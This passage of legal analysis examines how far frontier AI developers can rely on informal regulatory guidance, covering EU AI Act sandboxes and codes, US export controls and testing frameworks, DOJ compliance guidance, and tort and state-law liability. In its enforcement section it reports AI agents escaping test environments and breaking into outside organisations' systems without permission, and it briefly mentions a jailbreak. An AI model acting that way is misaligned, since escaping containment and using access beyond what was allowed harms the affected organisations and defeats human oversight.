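The sandbox rules cover AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants. A frontier developer's most important duties under the Act apply to the general-purpose model inside the product, so a developer cannot put a model into a national sandbox and ask whether it satisfies those duties.

The 2026 amendment allows, but does not require, the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox for AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. The sandbox can also admit systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A new ChatGPT or Claude product would seem to qualify, except for certain uses, such as in critical infrastructure or the courts. Smaller companies get priority. The AI Office alone supervises these systems, so their developers have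 little opportunity to choose among national regulators.

The ban on fines would protect a developer who followed the AI Office's guidance in this sandbox, but perhaps not for breaches of the model duties. Article 57(12) bars "administrative fines", the term the Act also uses for penalties concerning AI systems, whereas Article 101, which lets the Commission penalise model developers, refers only to "fines". A developer could reply that the ban covers all "infringements of this Regulation", but the Commission would probably have the better argument because the sandbox exists to test AI systems.

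### What the AI Office told model developers

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains. Providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk" under the Act, must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for another year. In the meantime it issued several kinds of informal guidance.

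The Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on who has to comply. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission said that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that it would base its enforcement on them.

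That statement has some legal force. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a cartel of heating-pipe makers, the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules for its own conduct. It can then depart from them in a particular case only if it gives reasons compatible with equal treatment. The pipe makers still lost, because a company must expect that the Commission may raise the general level of fines. An AI company that stayed below the one-third threshold could therefore object strongly to a surprise fine for past conduct, but it could not stop the Commission from lowering the threshold for the future.

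Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission judged it adequate in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the Act, signatories may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until harmonised standards exist, but they do not get the presumption of compliance that a standard gives. The Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code, and it must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. It can still investigate a signatory or decide that the company's risk assessment was poor.

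A company that does not sign the code must show in another adequate way that it complies. In the guidelines, the Commission suggested that such companies compare their own measures with the code, and warned that they might receive more requests for information. A company that rejects the voluntary code may therefore still have to explain itself by reference to it. In 2026, legislators removed one possible source of pressure by amending Article 56 to take away the Commission's power to approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU.

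The AI Office made its clearest promise in an FAQ about the code. It said it would not treat signatories as having broken the code, or reprimand them for violating the Act, if they did not carry out every commitment immediately. It would assume they were acting in good faith and help them comply. The promise lasted until 2 August 2026, when the Commission would begin enforcing the rules with fines.

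This was a small concession by the AI Office, since the Commission could not have fined anyone that year. The concession still matters if the Commission now examines what a signatory did in, say, October 2025. The company could argue that the Commission should not punish it for being slow to implement a commitment at that time, but this argument would not cover a commitment it was still ignoring a year later or deliberate concealment of a risk.

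### Legitimate expectation in EU law

The EU courts protect a legitimate expectation only if an authority gave precise, unconditional and consistent assurances that came from an authorised and reliable source. The Court of Justice applied this test in *Kahla Thüringen Porzellan* (2010), when it rejected a German porcelain maker's claim in a dispute over state aid. A company also cannot complain about a change of policy that a prudent and well-informed business would have foreseen.

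The AI Office's first-year promise meets this test quite well. It was specific about who would benefit and for how long, and the Office published it as an institution. A signatory could also satisfy the promise's condition of good faith. The Commission's statement that signatories enjoy more of its trust is far too vague to create a specific expectation.

*Schenker*, the 2013 case on mistaken legal advice, is also the main obstacle for a company that relied on a national authority. Freight companies in Austria had agreed on rates for domestic shipments. An Austrian court ruled in 1996 that the agreement was a "minor cartel", which national law allowed, and a law firm also advised that it was legal. After Commission inspections in 2007, the Austrian competition authority asked for the companies to be fined.

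The Court of Justice held that the national decision did not excuse the companies either. National competition authorities have no power to declare that an agreement complies with EU competition law, so they cannot give anyone a legitimate expectation that it does. In addition, the Austrian court had considered only Austrian law. The Court of Justice accepted that a national authority may find a breach without imposing a fine in exceptional cases, such as when a company has cooperated under a leniency programme.

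*Schenker* is about competition law, and no court appears to have applied it to the AI Act. Its reasoning about authority is easy to apply to the Act, because only the Commission can enforce the model duties, but its reasoning about fault is harder. The Austrian companies must have known that they were restricting competition, even if they misunderstood the law. The Commission can fine an AI developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, and a developer that has tested a model carefully may not know how much testing the Act requires.

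If the official who emailed the test-case developer that its tests "look sufficient" worked for a national authority, the email could not create a legitimate expectation about the model under *Schenker*, because no national authority could decide whether the tests met the Act's requirements. Advice from the developer's own lawyers agreeing with the email would not have protected the developer either.

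An email from the AI Office would come from a more suitable source but probably still fail, because its wording is no more precise under EU law than under British law. The developer would also have to explain why it relied on the email for two years after retraining the model and connecting it to new tools. In its guidelines, the Commission treats a model's life as starting with the main pre-training run and counts the developer's later changes as part of the same model. The developer could therefore argue that the email applied to the retrained version, but by the same reasoning it had a continuous duty to assess the model's risks.

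Article 57(12)'s ban on fines would not help the developer because it never joined a sandbox. Even if the developer had tested a chatbot built on the model in the AI Office's sandbox, it would have left the sandbox before the release, so the ban would probably not cover the later harm.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Before August 2026, the AI Office depended largely on cooperation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, said requests for information and access to models would become mandatory only then, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines. The maximum fine for model providers is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU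 AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies with systemic-risk models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the supervision before then as "very cooperative". He found that the Office now expected companies to have their documents ready and either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If Mätzler is right about the chapters, the Office expects more than the Act requires, because a company that rejects the code has to comply only with the Act's duties.

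The first serious dispute concerns accidents during testing. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations without permission. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

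Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said publicly that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

Whether the Act applies at all is uncertain. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported opposing views. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) recounts. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that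 a company had put an escaped agent into service. An unnamed Commission official argued instead that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

Scannell's reading of the words is more natural, because companies do not normally launch products by accident. Article 2(8) keeps real-world testing within the Act's scope, but legislators were thinking of planned trials, and these break-ins were not planned. The Commission may do better to argue, as Bloomberg's sources described, that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. It can point to its July 2025 guidelines, which already treated a model's lifecycle as beginning with pre-training. But the guidelines cannot override an exemption in the Act, so this argument is easier to make about a model that the company also sells in the EU.

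A developer may also count as putting a model into service when its own staff start using it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act covers internal use unless a company developed and deployed the model solely for scientific research, though it calls the question open. It would be hard to claim that a model that helps staff with everyday work is purely for research. The Commission would have more difficulty arguing that the Act covers a model that was only being tested, as in these incidents.

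An investigation can end without a fine. If a model developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office a similar power to accept commitments from providers of AI systems, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Such a decision would protect a developer much more firmly than guidance does, but the developer would take on duties that the Commission can enforce.

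The Commission is also drafting procedural rules for cases about AI systems. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, supports the proposed safeguards for access to the case file. Access could help a company prove what officials had told it.

The unnamed official also told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase". This would not give other developers a legitimate expectation that they could test as they like. Nobody knows who the official was or whether they had authority to commit the Commission, and the promise did not cover models that escape. OpenAI and Anthropic could not have relied on it, since the official spoke months after the break-ins. They could more usefully cite the disagreement among lawyers as evidence that any breach was an honest mistake about unclear law, which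 might at least reduce a fine.

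## What the US government has told frontier developers

The EU's AI Office has a statute to interpret, but the US Congress has not decided what tests a frontier model must pass or told any agency to approve models before release. Federal officials have instead used an executive order, an unpublished testing framework, requests to individual companies, a set of voluntary commitments and a memo to prosecutors. These give developers at best a de facto safe harbour.

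### The voluntary framework

The White House started work on the order after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was very good at hacking. President Trump pulled an early draft on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. Under that draft, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the government would have asked developers to share their models with it for up to 90 days. On 2 June, Trump signed the final version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set the period at 30 days.

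Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model" and could give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its early release to "trusted partners". The developer could also work with officials to choose those partners. The public might wait longer than 30 days, since the partners would get the model first. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified process for measuring how well they can attack computer systems. A developer may therefore not know the threshold until an official discloses it.

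The order's two disclaimers state that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and that nobody can use the order to enforce a right against the government. Trump also promised nothing to developers who take part, which is presumably why Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* questioned whether taking part was worthwhile for them.

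Most early readers thought the order was mild. Two contributors to Lawfare called the section on frontier models "conspicuously hands-off", and CSIS used the headline *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. A writer for Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have required licences, because the order invoked no statute allowing it. The writer expected the courts to stop any attempt.

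### The export-control action

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. Fable 5 had gone on sale three days earlier (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Americans lost access as well. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, apparently triggered the decision. It calls the decision arbitrary because officials had done no formal testing and had agreed no threshold for what was too dangerous. The models returned on 1 July (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

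Under export-control law, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology can count as an export to that person's country. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, this "deemed export" theory fits an AI model badly. A model's answers don't exist until somebody asks for them, and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has said that potential access alone is not a release. Commerce could in principle have put the model itself on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, belonged to a Biden-era rule that BIS rescinded in May 2025. No court appears to have ruled on the June action.

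BIS regularly writes to individual companies, and the legal effect depends heavily on the kind of letter. A company that is unsure whether it needs an export licence can ask for an advisory opinion, in which BIS explains how it interprets the rules or whether it would be likely to grant a licence. Even with an opinion, a company that needs a licence must still apply for one.

BIS can also write to a company unprompted to say that it needs a licence for particular exports, for example when BIS sees an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a foreign military. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It binds the company at once, although no published rule has changed and competitors may still be free to sell similar products. BIS can give the notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. In August 2022 Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it to get a licence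 before selling its best AI chips to China. General rules followed about six weeks later.

An official's oral advice that a plan is lawful therefore gives a company almost nothing to enforce, as the nonprofit in *Heckler* found, but an oral notice from BIS can make that plan illegal the same day.

The company would also find the notice hard to challenge. In 2018 Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the parts that require agencies to give reasons for changing position and to warn a licence holder before revoking its licence, so *Regents* and *Clarke* would be of little use. The company would have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

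### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners. It said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and was limiting the launch "at their request". It added that it did not want the arrangement to become the "long-term default". Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news" in a tweet and said OpenAI was working towards general release as fast as it could. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the federal government, though OpenAI said only that it had told the government who they were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

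In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this amounts to licensing. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps together mean the government now sets the standard a model must meet, decides who can use it early and chooses when the public gets it. He also thinks OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional when it had just seen Anthropic lose two products.

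Commentators with different politics reached the same conclusion. When Trump signed the order, a contributor to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that it would work as involuntary preapproval, and later counted both episodes as confirmation. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought OpenAI's case settled whether the government was singling Anthropic out.

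The government can reply that the order expressly rules out licensing, that OpenAI agreed to a request, and that the export controls were a separate response to a security problem. Two cases in two weeks are also only thin evidence of a system. But a request carries an implied threat when the government has recently imposed export controls, and the administration has done little to dispel that impression. It reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October Conner was still asking which models it covered, who could read it and whether a developer that joined could share models with foreign governments. The Information (November 2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not say.

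Whether the go-ahead for GPT-5.6 was a licence matters in law. If it was, OpenAI could cite *Clarke* to argue that officials must normally warn it and let it fix the problem before withdrawing permission. Government lawyers would cite Trump's own disclaimer to argue that OpenAI never needed permission and so never received any. By denying that it licenses models, the government can delay a release without owing the developer the protections it would owe a licence holder.

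Secrecy also limits the government, because the fair-notice rule would make it hard to punish a developer for departing from a framework the developer had never seen. But the rule would not stop BIS from using export controls again, since a restriction on future sales is not a punishment.

### What a developer can infer from a government test

Government testing of AI models began before the order. Since 2024, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, and many other leading laboratories joined in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and standards but does not police companies.

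The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that NIST's agreements with the two companies gave it access to major models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency, so outsiders cannot easily check what the companies agreed about endorsement. NIST's standard agreements for joint research forbid partners from implying that NIST endorses their products, and the testing agreements probably include a similar rule. The American and British institutes were also cautious when they published their tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, calling the findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

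| What officials do | What a developer can reasonably infer | How it might help later |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model and say nothing | They did not object in the time available | It shows what the government knew |
| Say that the results look good | One or more officials were satisfied with those tests | It may be evidence that the law was unclear |
| Withdraw a request to delay the launch | The government no longer opposes the launch | It makes a penalty for launching harder to justify |
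| Confirm in writing that a named law allows the release | The agency has taken a legal position on the facts it was given | It supports a fair-notice defence if the signatory had authority |

Silence is the hardest to interpret. Officials may have found nothing, run out of time or found something they were not free to disclose. The last is more plausible here than with most regulators, because the benchmarks are classified and the order directs agencies to share their assessments only "as appropriate". Silence also does not rule out problems that officials did not look for. The framework is about hacking, so a developer could not infer that the government was content with how its model handled questions about biological weapons, for example.

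The German judges in Cologne were partly reassured by the Irish regulator's decision not to act against Meta. But the Irish regulator enforced the law in question, whereas CAISI enforces no laws and cannot bind the agencies that do. Anthropic had been giving CAISI access to its models for about two years when another part of CAISI's parent department forced the company to withdraw two of them.

A favourable remark carries slightly more weight. The green light for GPT-5.6 must have meant that somebody with influence had stopped objecting, and the same officials would look foolish if they later treated the launch itself as misconduct. But nobody has published what those officials concluded or which laws they considered, so a developer can't treat permission to launch as a finding that its safeguards are adequate.

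An actual assurance would need to name the law, describe the model and commit an agency that enforces that law. The disclaimer of rights in Trump's order would weaken such an assurance but might not remove all its legal weight, because the disclaimer is about the order itself and a court might treat a later letter to one company separately.

If the official who told the test-case developer that its tests "look sufficient" worked at CAISI, the developer would have a competent tester's technical opinion, which would be useful evidence that it took testing seriously. The opinion would not be a legal conclusion, which the official would have had no authority to give. It would also cover only the model CAISI tested, so the developer would have needed to offer the retrained version, with its new tools, for further testing.

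### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that they promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits that could later be turned into legislation. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

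*Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) says that the Accord creates no legally binding rules. "Morally binding" is not a legal category, and the moral obligation seems to fall only on the companies. The reported terms include no promise by the government to leave signatories alone, so the Accord is worth less to them than the AI Office's one-year promise of leniency was to signatories of the EU code.

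The government has since become more specific. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). It is odd that the companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due.

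A company that misses a deadline breaks no law, but it would break a public promise to the president shortly after the government showed it could take a model off the market. It might also worry about enforcers who treat broken public promises as deception. On the day the White House announced the deadlines, the Justice Department gave prosecutors a reason to read the Accord.

### The Justice Department's memo

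The Department of Justice (2026) announced on 3 December that it had worked with its new AI task force to issue guidance for prosecutors on evaluating compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. According to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026), the task force coordinates the department's civil and criminal work on AI and is its main link to the White House on AI.

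*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department wrote that its nine-page memo "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular technology, testing method, record-keeping or compliance structure. The department also said that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI. Prosecutors "may credit" a risk-based compliance programme that gives AI enough attention and resources, "even if it fails to prevent misconduct." Detecting a problem in time to fix and report it can strongly support a finding that a company's programme was working.

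These promises are not entirely new, because the department's general guidance on compliance programmes had long contained a similar sentence about credit. The department added questions about AI to that guidance in September 2024. Because the promises use the word "may", prosecutors are also free to give no credit. An excellent AI programme therefore gives a company an argument to make to the prosecutor deciding whether to charge it, but not the complete defence in court that an employer has when it relies on a Wage and Hour opinion letter.

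Courts would probably not enforce the memo if a prosecutor ignored it. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), an IRS agent recorded a taxpayer without the approval that the agency's own manual required. The Supreme Court still let prosecutors use the recordings, because neither the Constitution nor a statute required the approval. The justices also noted that the taxpayer had not relied on the manual. A developer that had built its compliance programme around the December memo could point to that difference, but it would still have to show that a prosecutor had promised it something.

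For frontier developers, the most valuable statement is probably that unplanned AI behaviour does not by itself create criminal liability. In the June order, Trump had told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. OpenAI and Anthropic had reason to want clarification, because their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Prosecutors will instead ask about wilful participation and wilful blindness. In a patent case that borrowed from criminal law, the Supreme Court defined wilful blindness as believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. An isolated escape would rarely meet that definition, but a developer that stopped monitoring its agents after several escapes would be at greater risk of liability.

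The memo gives little support to developers that take only minimal precautions. Smalley reports that prosecutors will expect companies to explain what tools they use to track risks, what their AI has authority to do and how managers learn of incidents. Permissions and an instruction to "follow the law" are not enough on their own. The department also cited the Accord on the need for rigorous internal controls, so commitments that six companies made voluntarily may now influence how prosecutors judge companies that never signed it.

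This is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing new is required, but it may be consistent with the Justice Department's limits on using guidance. Those limits have changed with each administration since 2017, when Attorney General Jeff Sessions told the department to stop issuing documents that in effect bound the public without formal rulemaking. In January 2018 Associate Attorney General Rachel Brand told civil litigators that they "may not use noncompliance with guidance documents" to prove that somebody broke the law, as Crowell & Moring's *Financial Regulators Have Gotten the Memo* (2018) recounts. About a year later the department wrote both policies into its manual for prosecutors, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2019). The Biden administration dropped them in 2021. In 2025 the department issued a memo titled "Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents",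 which Stradley Ronon's *DOJ Issues Flurry of New Directives* lists among a batch of 14.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's 2017 memo, Sessions defined guidance to include statements of general application that advise outsiders about their legal rights and obligations, whatever their title. He excluded internal instructions telling staff how to do their jobs. The December memo resembles both, because the department addressed it to prosecutors but published it to give companies "predictability". Even if the 2017 memo's limits apply, they only stop prosecutors from treating a departure from the December memo as an offence. A prosecutor with evidence of an actual crime, such as fraud, can still give a company less credit because it ignored the December memo.

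The Federalist Society's *Reconsidering the Legal Status of Agency Guidance* notes that the manual still allowed some proper uses of guidance. Brand had given the example of a document that simply explains a legal duty. Evidence that a company read the document can help prove it knew about the duty. After December 2026, a large developer would find it hard to claim that nobody had told it to monitor its agents.

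Guidance can also help the defence. Crowell & Moring point out that the 2018 limits do not stop companies from citing guidance in their own favour, and that reasonable reliance on SEC staff guidance can help rebut an allegation of intent to defraud. A developer could use the December memo in the same way, by showing that it followed the department's advice and so did not deliberately ignore the risk.

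If prosecutors investigated the test-case developer, the email would show that managers had sought an outside view of their safety tests before the release. It would not help with the next two years, when the developer retrained the model and gave it new tools. Prosecutors would want to know who approved those tools, what the developer tested afterwards and whether anyone reported problems. Dated records of those decisions would probably help the developer more than a second favorable email.

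## Courts, other enforcers and injured people

The Justice Department decides only what federal prosecutors do. Even if a developer satisfies them, a state attorney general or the family of someone its product harmed can still take it to court, before a judge who has given it no assurances.

An authority can promise restraint in using its own powers, but it cannot waive other people's claims unless a legislature lets it. The Commission's letters to French perfume makers did not bind the courts, and the CFPB's letter to Upstart did not bind states or borrowers. A company in an EU sandbox must still pay for the damage its tests cause.

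State attorneys general can act without an AI statute by using general laws on consumer protection, privacy, civil rights and child safety (National Law Review, *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators*, 2026). *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. A Justice Department task force challenges state AI laws, but it would find a general ban on deceiving consumers much harder to attack than a law written for AI.

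### Following guidance in a negligence case

A person who sues a company for negligence must show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, treats compliance with a statute as evidence that a company took care (section 16). A jury may still decide that the company should have done more, unless the extra precaution would have broken the law. Informal guidance ranks below a statute, so following it is unlikely to protect a company more than complying with a statute would.

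Regulators often base guidance on what companies already do, but courts do not let an industry set its own standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but the tugs had no working receivers, and few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a cheap and useful device. An AI developer could likewise be held liable for skipping an affordable test, even if every other laboratory skipped it and an official had approved of the practice.

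The test-case developer could show a jury the email saying that its tests "look sufficient". The claimant's lawyer would ask how long the official had spent on the tests and whether anyone at the regulator had checked the results. The judge might also limit how the jury used the email, because the opinion of an official who doesn't testify is hearsay if the developer offers it to prove that the tests were good. The developer could still offer the email to show what its managers believed.

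The email would help the developer more against a demand for punitive damages. A claimant seeking them generally has to prove something close to conscious disregard of a danger, which is difficult if the developer asked a regulator about its tests and got an encouraging reply.

English judges have sometimes given official standards more weight. In *Budden v BP Oil* (1980), children sued oil companies over lead in petrol. The companies had kept within the limits in government regulations, and the Court of Appeal threw out the claims because a court should not set a stricter national limit than the one Parliament had approved. Parliament has approved no comparable standard for frontier models, and an official's email carries much less authority than a regulation.

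In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can escape liability if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, but advice it was free to ignore would not count as a legal requirement.

### Why formal approval may not be enough

*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned a drug label that the FDA had approved, and such approval is much stronger than informal guidance. Diana Levine, a professional musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine. A clinician injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a risky method called IV push. The drug reached an artery, and Levine lost her forearm to gangrene. The label mentioned the danger but included no instruction to use a safer intravenous drip instead.

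A Vermont jury found that Wyeth should have given a stronger warning, and Levine's award came to about $6.8 million. Wyeth argued that the FDA's approval pre-empted her claim, meaning that federal law displaced the state law she relied on. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. Wyeth could have obeyed both federal and state law, because FDA rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, and Wyeth had no clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the change.

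Wyeth also relied on the FDA's statement that lawsuits like Levine's interfered with the agency's work. The FDA had put this statement in the preamble to a 2006 regulation without first asking for comments on it, and it contradicted the agency's earlier position. The justices gave it no weight. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), another drug case, the Court added that only agency action with the force of law can pre-empt a state claim of this kind, so an email, a speech or a government tester's good opinion cannot.

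Formal approval sometimes defeats a claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred a patient's suit over a heart catheter that had passed the FDA's most demanding review, because Congress had expressly forbidden states to add their own requirements for such devices. Congress has not done this for frontier models. A developer is also normally free to add safeguards after officials have tested its model, so it could seldom argue, as Wyeth did, that federal law prevented it from making its product safer.

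### Guidance as evidence against a developer

A claimant can use guidance to prove that a developer knew about a danger or could easily have known. Breaking a safety statute often counts as negligence in itself. Ignoring guidance does not, but a court may let the jury consider the guidance as evidence of what careful companies do.

For example, NIST's Generative AI Profile, a voluntary guide from 2024, lists the risk that people may become emotionally entangled with an AI system. A company sued over a user's dependence on a chatbot would struggle to argue that nobody had foreseen the problem. NIST would not have meant to create a legal duty, but the claimant would be citing the guide only to show what was known at the time.

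The test-case developer's own letter could be used in the same way. If the letter told the regulator about tests for one danger, the developer can't later deny having thought of that danger. If the official had asked for another test and the developer had released the model without running it, the developer would probably be worse off than if it had never written.

Companies also create standards for themselves. The National Law Review article warns that investigators will compare a company's public claims with what its engineers and tests showed privately. American courts often admit a company's internal safety policy as evidence without treating it as the legal standard, partly because they do not want to punish firms for setting stricter rules than the law requires. Even so, a jury may think less of a company that published a policy and then ignored it.

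### State laws that give guidance legal effect

A legislature can give a guidance document more legal weight, as Texas did in the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026. The act bans developing or deploying AI with certain harmful aims, such as encouraging people to hurt themselves. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

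Lawmakers wrote NIST's profile into one of the defences, but following it is not enough by itself. A company is not liable if it discovers a violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the latest version of the profile or another recognised framework. It is also not liable if it discovers the violation by following a state agency's guidelines, by testing, or through feedback from anyone who believes one has occurred.

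Read literally, the last of these could cover a company that first heard of the problem from the attorney general, so a court will probably look for a narrower meaning. A defence for violations found through internal review is also an odd fit for bans that mostly depend on intent, because a company usually knows what it intended without a review. Because the defence refers to the latest version of the profile, NIST can change what Texas companies need to do without a vote in the Texas legislature.

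The Texas Legislature gave injured people no right to sue under the act, and the defence applies only when the attorney general sues under it. A family bringing an ordinary negligence claim could still argue that a company should have done more than NIST suggested.

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025 (Cal OES, 2025), requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Office can adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead. California treats a developer that complies with the document as having met the state's reporting duty, but a developer that fails to comply breaks California law.

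A nonbinding federal document can therefore become binding on a developer that chooses it. The arrangement covers only incident reports, so it does not protect a developer whose safety tests were poor. The federal government's unpublished testing framework would be unlikely to qualify, because California can hardly compare its own rules with standards it has not seen.

SB 53 can also turn voluntary standards into enforceable promises. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and explain how they use national and international standards in it. An analysis for the California Legislature noted that the bill did not prescribe particular standards for these disclosures. But the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million if a developer fails to follow its published framework. A developer that promised in its framework to run a test recommended by NIST could therefore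 be penalized for not running it, even though NIST did not require the test.

Neither state went as far as Ohio did for cybersecurity in 2018. An Ohio business whose security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, including NIST's, has a defence to tort claims over a data breach. Lawmakers can therefore protect firms from claims by injured people as well as from regulators, but they have to decide whether the guidance is good enough to justify leaving some of those people without compensation.

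### The 2026 suits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company and Sam Altman of marketing ChatGPT as safe while knowing that it could encourage suicide, help people plan violence and foster dependence in teenagers. It brings ten claims, including negligence, defective design and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of Florida's consumer law.

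Florida says it is suing only under state law, but it uses federal law to help show that OpenAI acted unfairly. One claim relies on the FTC's rule requiring parental consent before an online service collects data from children under 13. That rule is a binding regulation, so it carries more legal weight than guidance. The claim also shows how a state can enforce a federal regulator's standard through its own law, whether or not the regulator acts.

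Florida relies more on OpenAI's own safety policy. It alleges that OpenAI spent one week evaluating GPT-4o when the model needed months of testing, and that this fell short of the company's Preparedness Framework. Florida refers to official guidance only indirectly, by quoting a report on teenagers and AI companions from Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group. The report cites a February 2025 advisory from Australia's online safety regulator. Florida uses the passage to explain the danger and does not claim that OpenAI read the advisory.

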